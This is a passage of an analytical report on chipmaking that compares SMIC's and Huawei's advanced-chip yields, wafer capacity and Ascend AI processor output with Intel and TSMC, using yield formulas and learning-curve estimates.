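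Graphics performance improved more. In two standard tests, the Kirin 9030 Pro is 70 to 79 per cent faster than its predecessor, on a chip of nearly the same area. It roughly equals the best Android chips of 2022, while today's best are about two and a half to three times as fast. Phone buyers can tolerate that gap. The poor energy efficiency matters more in a data centre, where electricity and cooling limit how many chips an operator can run.

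### Yield

A teardown cannot measure yield because every chip that reaches a shop has passed its tests. The best-known public figure is a rumour reported by Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*. Their sources in China said that N+2 had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice the rate of TSMC's N5 and N6. They found some support for this in the clean structures visible under the microscope and in how little one Huawei phone differed from another. They rejected a rumoured yield of 10 per cent as nonsense, but conceded that their own evidence was not conclusive.

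Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, used a gloomier assumption in a 2026 study of Huawei's chips. It supposed that 70 per cent of an earlier Kirin chip, 137 square millimetres in area, come out working. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. Epoch AI meant this as an illustration and did not measure it. The simple yield formula, e^(−A×D), turns these defect rates into the following shares of working chips:

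| Piece of silicon | Area | 0.07 defects per cm² (TSMC, by the 2023 rumour) | 0.14 (SMIC, by the 2023 rumour) | 0.26 (SMIC, Epoch AI's assumption) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | 1.4 cm² | 91% | 82% | 69% |
| Ascend 950, one of two dies | 4.0 cm² | 76% | 57% | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, one of two dies | 6.65 cm² | 63% | 39% | 18% |
| Largest practical die | 8.0 cm² | 57% | 33% | 12% |

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer, and Huawei joins two large ones in each Ascend processor. The formula ignores both the spare circuits that rescue some flawed dies and the dies that work but run too slowly to sell. N+3 may do worse than either SMIC column shows because it needs more patterning steps than N+2, or better because SMIC has had three more years of practice, and no published data show which.

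Huawei's Ascend 910C of 2025 has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and many of those dies reportedly came from TSMC. For the Ascend 950 of 2026, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei reduced the die size to about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. Patel and colleagues had expected SMIC to be making large AI dies by about 2025, but Huawei's move to smaller dies suggests that they were too optimistic.

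### Wafers

SemiAnalysis gives the highest estimate of capacity, in a study of Huawei's production plans. It put SMIC's capacity for 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. The figures measure what the installed machines could process, which may be well above what SMIC ships.

The lowest figure comes from unnamed sources who told Nikkei in February that China as a whole was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of such chips, presumably per month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). China's target was 100,000 within one to two years. Some of the sources added that Beijing wanted another 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030, which would be more than twenty times current output and seems more like an aspiration than a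 plan.

The estimates differ partly because some measure capacity and others output, and growth during 2026 may explain more of the gap. TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%* (2025) cited a Taiwanese press report that SMIC would double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. Any estimate from 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month is defensible for late 2026.

SMIC's accounts combine old and new processes, so they do not narrow the range, but they do show that the company has little spare capacity. James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that it ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect higher prices. In July, Liang and Li (2026) described SMIC's capacity in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the ability to design them.

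Ahmad and Wagner say that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, on government orders. Hua Hong should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. That is a small addition for now, but it means China's 7-nanometre production no longer depends on one company.

### Ascend output and the memory shortage

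AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as logic. HBM consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of a computer, and holds the numbers that make up an AI model. The processor has to read those numbers repeatedly as the model writes an answer, and if the memory is slow, the processor is idle much of the time.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's total rises from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. It based Huawei's 2026 figure on how much memory the company could get from each source and how many processors that memory would equip.

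| Processor | Units in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled Samsung HBM, stretched by smuggled supplies |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship, but the figures that make it up are less certain. The 750,000 is a production plan reported in the press. To estimate smuggling, Epoch AI looked for unusually high revenue at two memory distributors, assumed the excess came from restricted sales, and converted it into gigabytes of memory at $15 each. Epoch AI calls that estimate highly speculative.

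The 910C is also poor evidence of what China can manufacture. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC logic and Korean memory inside it. Government sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend logic dies, all of which ended up with Huawei. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reported that this was enough for some 750,000 processors, since each 910C takes two dies and, according to industry sources, about 75 per cent survive packaging.

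Epoch AI converts each processor into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. By this measure, Huawei's 2026 production comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much computing power, or 6 per cent at the top of the uncertainty range. Nvidia ships about four times as many processors, and each is on average six or seven times as fast. Epoch AI's totals also imply that Huawei's 910C equals about 0.8 of an H100 and its newer 950 only about 0.5. That drop is roughly in line with the 950's smaller dies, which give it about 60 per cent as much computing silicon as the 910C.

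These figures are based on peak speed. Epoch AI suspects that the real gap is wider because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and leaves more of the hardware idle. But the 950DT reads memory about as fast as an H100. If Epoch AI's guess of $20,000 for the Huawei chip is right, it may cost no more per unit of performance than Nvidia's current B300 for work that depends on memory speed.

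#### Memory or wafers?

Epoch AI names HBM as the main bottleneck, while Liang and Li name wafers. A rough calculation suggests both can be right. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table need about 2.9 million good dies if a quarter of the packages fail. A wafer holds about 140 of these dies, and 50 to 80 of them would work at the two SMIC defect rates above. Huawei would therefore need 3,000 to 5,000 wafers a month, well below even the lowest estimate of capacity. Every ten million phones with a chip the size of the Kirin 9030 would take about 2,500 more wafers a month, and Huawei sells phones in the tens of millions.

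If Nikkei's sources are right, Huawei alone could fill more than half of China's advanced capacity, leaving other chip designers to compete for the rest. If SemiAnalysis is right, SMIC could process many more wafers of Huawei's Ascend chips than Huawei has memory for. In either case, Huawei would run short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before it ran short of wafers.

China is only starting to produce its own HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was devoting 5,000 DRAM wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI uses those numbers as year-end rates and assumes that a new wafer takes five months to become part of a finished processor. Those two timing assumptions cut its estimate of 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, so the 240,000 in the table could be quite inaccurate.

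Until now a stockpile has covered most of the shortfall. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. This is why Huawei split the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR has slower memory and handles the calculation-heavy stage in which a model processes a prompt. Huawei saves the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles the stage in which the model generates its answer.

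Counting only processors with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has argued that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's numbers support a claim that strong only if we exclude processors with foreign or slower memory, which make up most of Huawei's production this year.

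### The chips in use

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its power capacity at 170 megawatts. Epoch AI dated the buildings from satellite photographs, in which blurred cooling fans and parked cars suggest that a hall is running. It estimated the power capacity from the size of the cooling equipment, then used Huawei's disclosures and the efficiency of the Ascend 910B and 910C chips to estimate the computing power.

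Horinger reached its present size in August 2026, about two years after the world's largest data centre did. According to Epoch AI's list of record holders, the record was about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and it has doubled about every seven months. At that pace, the largest site would have had about 1.2 million by August 2026, and Horinger about 7 per cent as much. A single site is a poor guide to China's total, which includes Nvidia chips in other companies' data centres. Part of Horinger's computing power also comes from TSMC, through the 910C.

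DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer and a demanding customer, now uses Huawei's newer Ascend chips. On 1 December 2026 it released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950 and said the system was already handling substantial traffic from real users, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The median user waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin and then received about 138 tokens a second, which is fast.

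The conditions were favourable. The machines were 950DTs, the version with HBM, and 97.2 per cent of the input was already cached from earlier requests, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). Of the 930,000 input tokens credited to each processor per second, only 26,000 therefore needed fresh work. Caching is normal and DeepSeek was describing a real service, so the figures are fair, but they don't measure the chip alone. DeepSeek did not say how many Ascends it uses or what share of its traffic they carry, and the software also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell.

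Even so, this is good evidence that a Huawei processor can serve a modern model to paying customers. Training a model is more demanding. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, nevertheless expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. They argue that DeepSeek cannot buy enough computing power elsewhere, and that Huawei needs a leading AI developer to prove that its chips work.

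### The gap in quality and the gap in volume

SMIC is about six years behind TSMC in process quality. SMIC's N+3 process has half the transistor density of N3P, the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's Rubin processors. Epoch AI puts N3P's density at 224 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC's yield is probably lower too, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

The gap in volume depends on whether one counts wafers, transistors or AI computing power. TSMC's capacity for N2 alone is heading for 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026), compared with 20,000 to 60,000 for all of China's 7-nanometre-class production. Even at the density of N3P, which is lower than N2's, those wafers would carry three to ten times as many transistors as China's, before accounting for yield or TSMC's other advanced lines.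 In AI computing power, Huawei is behind Nvidia by a factor of about 25, or about 200 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese HBM.

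## How did Intel lose its lead, and where does it stand now?

Intel led chipmaking for decades, and in 2017 it told investors that it was about three years ahead. TSMC passed it little more than a year later, around 2018, and has led since. Intel has been trying to recover, with plenty of money and access to any machine it wanted. By the end of 2026 it had caught up with TSMC on some measures but was still years behind on others.

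### The lead Intel claimed in 2017

Intel was first with several of this century's main advances in transistors. In 2003 it introduced strained silicon, in which the crystal is stretched or squeezed so that current flows faster. In 2007 it began using a metal gate over a "high-k" insulator, which reduced the current leaking through the gate. In 2012 it shipped the first FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around a raised fin. TSMC followed about four years later with high-k metal gates and about three years later with FinFETs.

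At its Technology and Manufacturing Day in March 2017, Intel based its claim of a three-year lead on density. Rivals' 10-nanometre processes, then reaching the market, were about as dense as the 14-nanometre process Intel had used since 2014. Intel expected its own 10-nanometre process to be a full generation ahead of theirs. The same day, Mark Bohr, a senior Intel engineer, proposed a standard formula for density so that people would no longer be misled by node names. Ahmad and Wagner used that formula to compare SMIC's N+3 with TSMC's N6.

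Intel's claim of a three-year lead was fair as a measure of how long rivals took to match the same node. But the process behind the claim was already almost three years old, and Intel had no successor in volume production.

### How the 10-nanometre process slipped

Intel planned to release its first 10-nanometre chips in 2016, but in July 2015 it delayed them to the second half of 2017. In April 2018 it told investors that volume production would not start until 2019. The only 10-nanometre product it shipped in 2018 was a small laptop processor with its graphics unit switched off. Intel began shipping 10-nanometre laptop chips in volume in mid-2019 and its main server chips in 2021.

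Intel's trouble began with its density target. A new node usually doubled transistor density, but Intel aimed for a 2.7-fold increase, from 37.5 million to 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre. The previous node had come late, and Intel meant to make up for longer intervals between nodes with larger increases in density.

That target required wires finer than Intel's machines could easily print. One exposure on the best DUV machine can print lines about 76 nanometres apart (twice the half-pitch of 38), and double patterning reduces the distance to 38. The finest wires in Intel's design had to be 36 nanometres apart, just under that limit, so they needed quadruple patterning.

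In the usual version of double patterning, the factory prints a line, coats its sides with a thin film and then removes the original, leaving two lines in place of one. Doing this again gives four. An error in the first line carries over to the others, and Ahmad and Wagner saw signs of this in SMIC's N+3, where the finest wires vary in width from 21.5 to 24 nanometres. The method produces only long parallel lines, so the factory needs more masks to cut them into useful lengths, and every mask has to line up with the rest. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told analysts in 2018 that some features took four, five or six patterning steps.

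EUV would have printed the same wires in one exposure. Intel had agreed in 2012 to invest about $4.1 billion in ASML, partly to speed up EUV. But the machines were not ready for production when Intel's engineers had to settle the 10-nanometre design, so they went ahead without EUV.

Intel also switched from copper to cobalt for the two lowest wiring layers. Copper wires need a lining to stop the metal from spreading into the insulator, and in a very narrow wire the lining takes up much of the space. Cobalt withstands high currents better but conducts less well, and no chipmaker had made wires from it in volume. Intel also moved each gate's electrical contact from beside the transistor to directly above it, which saves area but leaves very little room for misalignment. SMIC now does this on N+3, but TSMC didn't on N6.

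Introducing so many changes at once increased the risk. If five new techniques each independently ruin one chip in ten, only 59 per cent of chips survive. Combining techniques also makes it harder to find which one caused a given failure. Bob Swan, who succeeded Krzanich, later said that Intel had set itself a more aggressive goal just as progress was becoming harder.

TSMC took smaller steps. Its first 7-nanometre process, N7, also used only DUV, but its finest wires were 40 nanometres apart, far enough to make with double patterning. N7 was slightly less dense than Intel's 10-nanometre process and went into production on time. TSMC added EUV in 2019, on a variant called N7+ whose only customer, according to Ahmad and Wagner, was Huawei.

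Intel eventually got its process to work, renamed it Intel 7, and has sold a great many chips made on it. Its experience suggests that a company can mass-produce chips of this class without EUV, but that even a very experienced one may need years longer than it planned. SMIC is now trying to mass-produce chips with even finer wires, also without EUV.

### When TSMC passed Intel

The best date for Intel's loss of the lead is 2018. TSMC began volume production with its N7 process that spring, and Apple was selling phones with N7 chips by September. Intel's process of similar density reached volume about a year later. In 2019 AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, launched N7 chips for desktop computers and servers, so Intel then faced a competitor with better manufacturing in its own market.

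The gap then widened. TSMC introduced N5 in 2020. That July, Intel announced that its next process, its first to use EUV, was about twelve months behind its internal target. Intel did not sell chips made on that process, which it called Intel 4, until 2023, and by then it was three years behind TSMC. In 2024 Intel had TSMC make the main part of its Lunar Lake laptop processor.

To close a three-year gap in fifteen months, the follower has to move 3.4 times as fast as the leader. TSMC had not sped up that much. Intel lost its lead mainly because its own progress almost stopped. It took from 2014 to 2019 to advance by a single node, while TSMC went from its 16-nanometre process in 2015 to N7 in 2018.

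This is a limited precedent for China, because TSMC could buy the same machines as Intel. But it does show that the size of a lead in years can be a poor guide to how long the lead will last. Intel's later struggle is evidence that a lead can also be hard to close, since Intel faced no export controls and still hasn't regained the lead eight years after losing it.

### Intel's current process, 18A

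Intel began making chips in volume on 18A in late 2025, starting with Panther Lake, a laptop processor. Its first 18A server processor, Clearwater Forest, followed in the second quarter of 2026.

18A also made two large changes at once. It replaced fins with flat ribbons of silicon that the gate surrounds on all sides, a design called gate-all-around, and moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, admitted in June that trying to take too big a step had caused some of 18A's delays, according to TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026). He said Intel now stabilises the transistors' performance before working on yield month by month.

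#### Yield and output

Lip-Bu Tan, who became Intel's chief executive in 2025, said in November that the yield of 18A was 70 per cent (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). He called the yield he had inherited very poor. Tan did not define the 70 per cent figure, according to 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026). It could be the share of chips that work at all, the share that also meet their targets for speed and power, or the share that Intel can sell.

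The definition matters because another estimate is much higher. LaPedus reports in *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* that John Vinh, an analyst at KeyBanc Capital Markets, put the yield at 85 per cent last summer, up from 65 per cent a quarter earlier. Intel reported rising yields throughout, so Vinh's estimate and the lower one probably measure different things.

A yield also means little without the size of the chip. The main die in the larger versions of Panther Lake measures about 1.15 square centimetres. If the yields of 70 and 85 per cent both refer to that die, the simple yield formula gives 0.31 and 0.14 defects per square centimetre, respectively. At those defect rates, 8 and 33 per cent of AI processor dies measuring eight square centimetres would be flawless. Intel had already reported fewer than 0.4 defects per square centimetre in 2024, so Tan's 70 per cent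 may exclude chips that work but run too slowly. Intel avoids much of the yield loss of large dies by building its large server processors from many small ones.

Intel's 18A output is growing quickly from a low base. It rose by over 50 per cent from the first quarter to the second and beat the company's target by about 25 per cent, according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026). Intel doesn't publish wafer numbers, but *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) cites an estimate of up to 15,000 wafers a month at both sites. The total could be up to 15,000 if the estimate covers the two sites together, or up to 30,000 if it applies to each.

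#### Outside customers

Intel needs outside customers because leading-edge factories have become too expensive to run on one company's products alone. On 18 November Tan announced that Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A. Intel has not named the customer, which will use 18A-P, a refined version with better speed and power consumption that accepts designs made for 18A. In June 18A-P entered risk production, the stage when Intel makes small batches to prove the process. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use 18A-P, and that Intel did not explain how the new deal differs. Press reports also link Apple to 18A-P, but neither company has confirmed a deal.

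Earlier announcements are a reason for caution. Microsoft said in February 2024 that it planned to make a chip on 18A, and Amazon announced a similar plan that September. Tan was still calling a customer the first in late 2026, so those plans had presumably not become firm production orders. Microsoft has now committed to Intel's newest packaging technology, which joins chips with small silicon bridges. Customers can buy that service for chips made elsewhere, so Microsoft's commitment is weak evidence about 18A.

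### The plan for 14A

Intel's next full node is 14A. In July 2025 Intel warned that it might not proceed with the node unless it found outside customers (The Next Platform, *fixing intel foundry is like stopping tripping down the stairs*, 2025). A year later it fully committed to 14A, citing progress with customers and stronger demand for its own products. Intel plans risk production in the second half of 2027 and high-volume production in 2028, the same year TSMC plans to start volume production of A14.

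In October Intel released a near-final version (0.9) of its 14A design kit, the rules and models that engineers need to design a chip for the process. However, Intel named no new outside customer for high-volume 14A production in its third-quarter results, according to *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026).

Intel says 14A has fewer defects and better transistors than 18A had at the same stage. In August Zinsner said Intel was reducing 14A's defects faster than on any process since its 22-nanometre one, which was among its best. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* cautions against reading too much into this, because a similar rate of improvement doesn't imply a similar number of defects, and inspection machines have changed so much since 2010 that Intel may now count different flaws. It is also uncertain when volume production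 will start. TechNews' *英特爾先進製程傳報捷，Intel 18A 製程良率提升，Intel 14A 估 2029 年量產* (2026), which covers an analysis by BlueFin Research Partners, puts it in 2029.

Intel plans to use ASML's newest EUV machines, known as High-NA, for 14A. They raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which reduces the finest half-pitch they can print from about 13 nanometres to about 8. TSMC has said its A14 process does not need them. Intel, which was late to adopt EUV, is adopting High-NA early, but it has kept a version of 14A that uses ordinary EUV in case the new machines cause delays.

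### Losses and the government's stake

Intel accounts for its factories as a separate business that sells wafers to Intel's product divisions. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that this business lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue was $6.7 billion, so it lost about 28 cents for every dollar of sales, down from 36 cents the quarter before. LaPedus puts the total loss from the start of 2024 to mid-2026 at $28 billion.

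Intel roughly halved the cost of making its main Panther Lake chip between January and July, and expected to cut it by a further 20 per cent by the end of the year.

Outside customers paid Intel's factories only $293 million in the second quarter, including for packaging and testing. That was about 5 per cent of the factories' revenue, up from $22 million a year earlier. Part of the increase came from reclassifying orders from Altera, a chip designer, which count as outside business since Intel sold a majority stake in it in September 2025.

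The biggest improvement has been in demand for Intel's own processors. AI data centres also need ordinary server processors, and Intel's third-quarter sales to data centres were $7.3 billion, up 78 per cent from a year earlier, according to Blackwood. This demand gives Intel's factories work while the company looks for outside customers, and makes it easier to raise money. Intel sold $23 billion of new shares and expected to invest more than $20 billion in 2026, about a third of what TSMC planned to spend.

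The US government is also a shareholder. Under a deal Intel announced in August 2025, the government received about 10 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion that it had already awarded to Intel under two support programmes but had not yet paid. Intel therefore gave up shares for money it had expected to receive as grants. The government took no seat on the board, but it got the right to buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 per cent, which discourages Intel from selling the factories.

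The deal may not have been entirely voluntary. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026), citing WIRED, reported that court documents indicate the Commerce Department told Intel the stake was not negotiable. A judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. The government wants the stake partly because it wants a leading-edge chipmaker whose factories are not in Taiwan. The stake makes Intel less likely to run out of money or abandon manufacturing, but it doesn't improve the yield of 18A.

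### How 18A compares with N2

18A and TSMC's N2 are the natural pair to compare. Both went into volume production in late 2025, and both use gate-all-around transistors.

| Measure | Intel 18A | TSMC N2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume production | late 2025 | late 2025 | none |
| Peak density, million transistors per mm² | about 183 | about 236 | N2 about 30% denser |
| Speed | no direct test | no direct test | unclear; Intel may be slightly ahead |
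| Backside power | yes | no, comes with A16 | Intel about a year ahead, on TSMC's schedule |
| Yield | 70% or 85%, undefined | unpublished | TSMC probably ahead |
| Wafers a month | 15,000 to 30,000 in mid-2026 | heading for 100,000 | TSMC 3 to 7 times as many |
| Outside customers | Socionext and one unnamed, both for 18A-P | AMD, MediaTek and others | TSMC far ahead |

The density figures are estimates. The 18A figure is derived from Ahmad and Wagner's comparison of 18A with N+3. They also calculated that an N2 chip stacked on an N3P chip would have 460 million transistors per square millimetre. Subtracting Epoch AI's 224 million for N3P leaves about 236 million for N2. In early 2025, TechInsights published higher figures, 238 million for 18A and 313 million for N2, but their ratio is almost the same.

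Intel's 18A is denser than TSMC's N5, from 2020, but less dense than the N3 generation, which TSMC started making at the end of 2022. By this measure Intel is at least three years behind, even though the two companies' newest processes entered production at about the same time.

TechInsights also estimated that 18A would be the faster of the two. The estimate starts from an older node and adds the improvements each company has claimed since, so it would be wrong if those claims were exaggerated. A proper test would compare the same circuit made on both processes.

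#### Backside power delivery

Intel has a clear lead in backside power. On an ordinary chip, all the wiring sits above the transistors. Electricity enters at the top and passes through a dozen or more layers of ever finer wires, losing voltage on the way. The power wires also take up space needed for signal wires, and space is tightest in the lowest layers.

To move the power wiring, Intel first builds the transistors and signal wires as usual. It then bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer for support and grinds away the silicon from the back until only a very thin layer remains. Finally, it builds thick power wires on the exposed back and connects them to the transistors through tiny vertical channels. Intel says this lets designers pack cells 5 to 10 per cent more tightly and makes chips up to 4 per cent faster at the same power. But it adds processing steps and makes the transistors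 harder to cool, because they now have wiring on both sides.

Backside power also makes the front of the chip easier to print. According to Ahmad and Wagner, 18A has wider spacing in its lowest wiring layer than any other leading-edge process. In Panther Lake, that spacing is 36 nanometres. Intel struggled to print the same spacing on its 10-nanometre process, but EUV can do it in one exposure.

TSMC's version, due with A16, connects the power wires directly to the transistors' contacts. This is harder to make than Intel's design but should save more space. Intel's advantage may therefore be short-lived, and so far it hasn't made up for the difference in density.

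#### Yield and customers

TSMC has not published a yield for N2. It said in 2025 that the process had fewer defects than N7, N5 and N3 had at the same point in their development. Those three processes later produced large volumes for outside customers, so TSMC is probably ahead of Intel on yield too, though nobody can reliably estimate by how much.

Intel is furthest behind TSMC in attracting outside customers. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter was $46.7 billion, all of it from other companies, while Intel's factories earned about $0.3 billion from outside customers in the second quarter. Even if 18A were as good as N2, Intel would need years to close this gap, because a chip designed for one company's process needs extensive redesign before another company can make it.

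### Is Intel ahead of China?

Yes, in manufacturing technology. The lag can be dated in the same way as SMIC's lag behind TSMC.

| Intel process | First volume production | Closest SMIC process | First known production or product | Same-node lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | 2014 | 14 nm | late 2019 | about 5 years |
| 10 nm, later Intel 7 | 2019 | N+2 | August 2023 | about 4 years |
| Intel 4 | 2023 | none yet | – | over 3 years so far |
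| 18A | late 2025 | none yet | – | about 1 year so far |

Treating SMIC's N+2 process as equivalent to Intel's 10-nanometre process slightly favours SMIC. The cell dimensions that Ahmad and Wagner give imply that N+2 has about 93 million transistors per square millimetre, 8 per cent fewer than Intel's process. N+3, which appeared in late 2025, is 12 per cent denser than Intel's process. If N+3 is used for the comparison instead, SMIC's lag behind Intel is six years.

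The latest Intel process that SMIC has matched is the last one Intel made without EUV. Intel's lead over China therefore depends heavily on EUV machines, which Intel can buy and SMIC can't. Intel also has experience with gate-all-around transistors and backside power, which depends less on purchased equipment. SMIC has shipped neither technology.

Intel's 18A is about 60 per cent denser than SMIC's N+3 when it uses its densest cells, and about 45 per cent denser with the larger cells that make up most of Panther Lake. Intel's lead in defects is less certain. If its 70 per cent yield refers to the Panther Lake die, 18A has more defects per square centimetre than SMIC's N+2, which is rumoured to have 0.14. That would not be surprising, since N+2 is simpler and SMIC had been making it for longer.

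Intel almost certainly makes more advanced wafers than China if Intel 7 and Intel 3 are counted. Intel has large factories for both processes, which are at least roughly comparable to SMIC's best. On its newest process, 18A, Intel makes 15,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, which may well be fewer than the 20,000 to 60,000 China makes on its best processes, the 7-nanometre class. Intel is also far smaller than SMIC as a contract manufacturer. SMIC took in about $3 billion in the second quarter, ten times what Intel's factories earned from outside customers, though most of SMIC's sales are of older chips and many of its Chinese customers have few other suppliers to choose from.

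Intel has no lead over China in AI processors, the main focus of the export controls. It missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million for its Gaudi AI chips, which TSMC made. Huawei's output of Ascend processors is far larger. Intel is preparing a new AI chip, the GPU D-Series, but for now the American lead over China in AI computing comes from Nvidia's designs and TSMC's factories.

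## Why is a lead in chipmaking hard to close?

A factory starting a new process usually has to throw away much of what it makes. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90 per cent of early output can be faulty, and that the share falls below 10 per cent once the factory has enough experience. Economists call this improvement learning by doing, and it favours whichever company has made the most wafers. A leader also has more money for the next factory, and knows things about its process that rivals can't learn from documents.

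### Yield and the size of the chip

Engineers raise yield by finding out why chips fail. They inspect wafers between steps, trace each kind of flaw to a machine or a chemical, change a setting and wait for the result. Because a leading-edge wafer takes about three months to finish, they can run only about four full trials in sequence each year, however much money they have. A factory that processes more wafers can test more changes at once and will notice rare flaws sooner.

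The benefit of a better process depends on the size of the chip, because in the simple yield formula, Y = exp(−A·D), the chip's area A multiplies the defect rate D.

AnandTech's *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* says that fewer than 0.5 defects per square centimetre is usually good, and gives 0.09 for TSMC's N7 process three quarters after high-volume production began. The table compares a factory close to TSMC's rate with a weaker one that is still within AnandTech's "good" range.

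| Chip | Area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.4 defects per cm² | Wafers the weaker factory needs, relative to the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 1.4 cm² | 87% | 57% | 1.5 times as many |
| AI processor | 6 cm² | 55% | 9% | 6 times as many |

The last column equals exp(A × 0.3), where 0.3 is the difference between the two defect rates, so the weaker factory's disadvantage grows exponentially with the area of the chip. Designers can avoid some of the loss by splitting the AI processor into four dies of 1.5 square centimetres. Then 55 per cent of the weaker factory's dies work instead of 9 per cent, because each defect ruins a quarter as much silicon. However, the packaging is more complicated, and signals take more time and energy to cross between dies. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips intact than the formula predicts.

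### How fast costs fall with experience

Irwin and Klenow studied DRAM chips, using quarterly figures from 1974 to 1992 for 32 companies and seven generations of chip. They had no data on costs, so they inferred each company's costs from the market price, the company's market share and an assumption about how strongly buyers respond to price. On average, costs fell by about 20 per cent each time a company's experience doubled. At that rate, a company with ten times a rival's experience would have costs about 52 per cent lower.

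Experience in this calculation includes some of what other companies learned. Irwin and Klenow found that a company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. But its rivals together had typically made more than three times as many chips, so they contributed more to its experience than its own production did.

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) does a similar analysis for foundries. Its main estimate is that costs fall by 22 per cent with each doubling of experience (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 28 per cent). The data are 17,089 responses to an industry survey between 2004 and 2019, in which chip designers reported the price, quantity and type of wafers they bought. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers that such companies buy worldwide. It gives only the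 country of the foundry, so the model treats each country as one company, which is reasonable for Taiwan (TSMC) and China (SMIC).

That number depends heavily on what counts as experience. When Goldberg and colleagues assumed that a foundry learns only from its own output of the same technology, the rate was 4.5 per cent. It rose to 12 per cent when they included the foundry's other technologies, and to 22 per cent when they added foreign foundries. The estimates differ because of how prices moved. For 90-nanometre wafers, foundries in Taiwan and Japan started with high prices and cut them quickly, while those in China entered later with lower prices that fell slowly. The economists interpret China's low starting price partly as learning from the earlier producers. They cannot rule out that China subsidised its early production, but followers in other countries also entered at lower prices.

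Their estimates can be used to calculate roughly how much this borrowed experience lowers a follower's costs. In their model, a wafer made abroad adds 14 per cent as much experience as one a foundry makes itself, and cost is proportional to experience raised to the power −0.36. Suppose the leader has made ten wafers for every one of the follower's, and ignore both companies' other technologies. The follower's costs are then about 1.7 times the leader's, or 2.3 times if it learns nothing from the leader. Cutting the follower off completely would therefore raise its costs by more than a third. The nodes in the survey are now well behind the leading edge, so the figures for today's leading nodes could be quite different.

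#### Does experience carry over to the next node?

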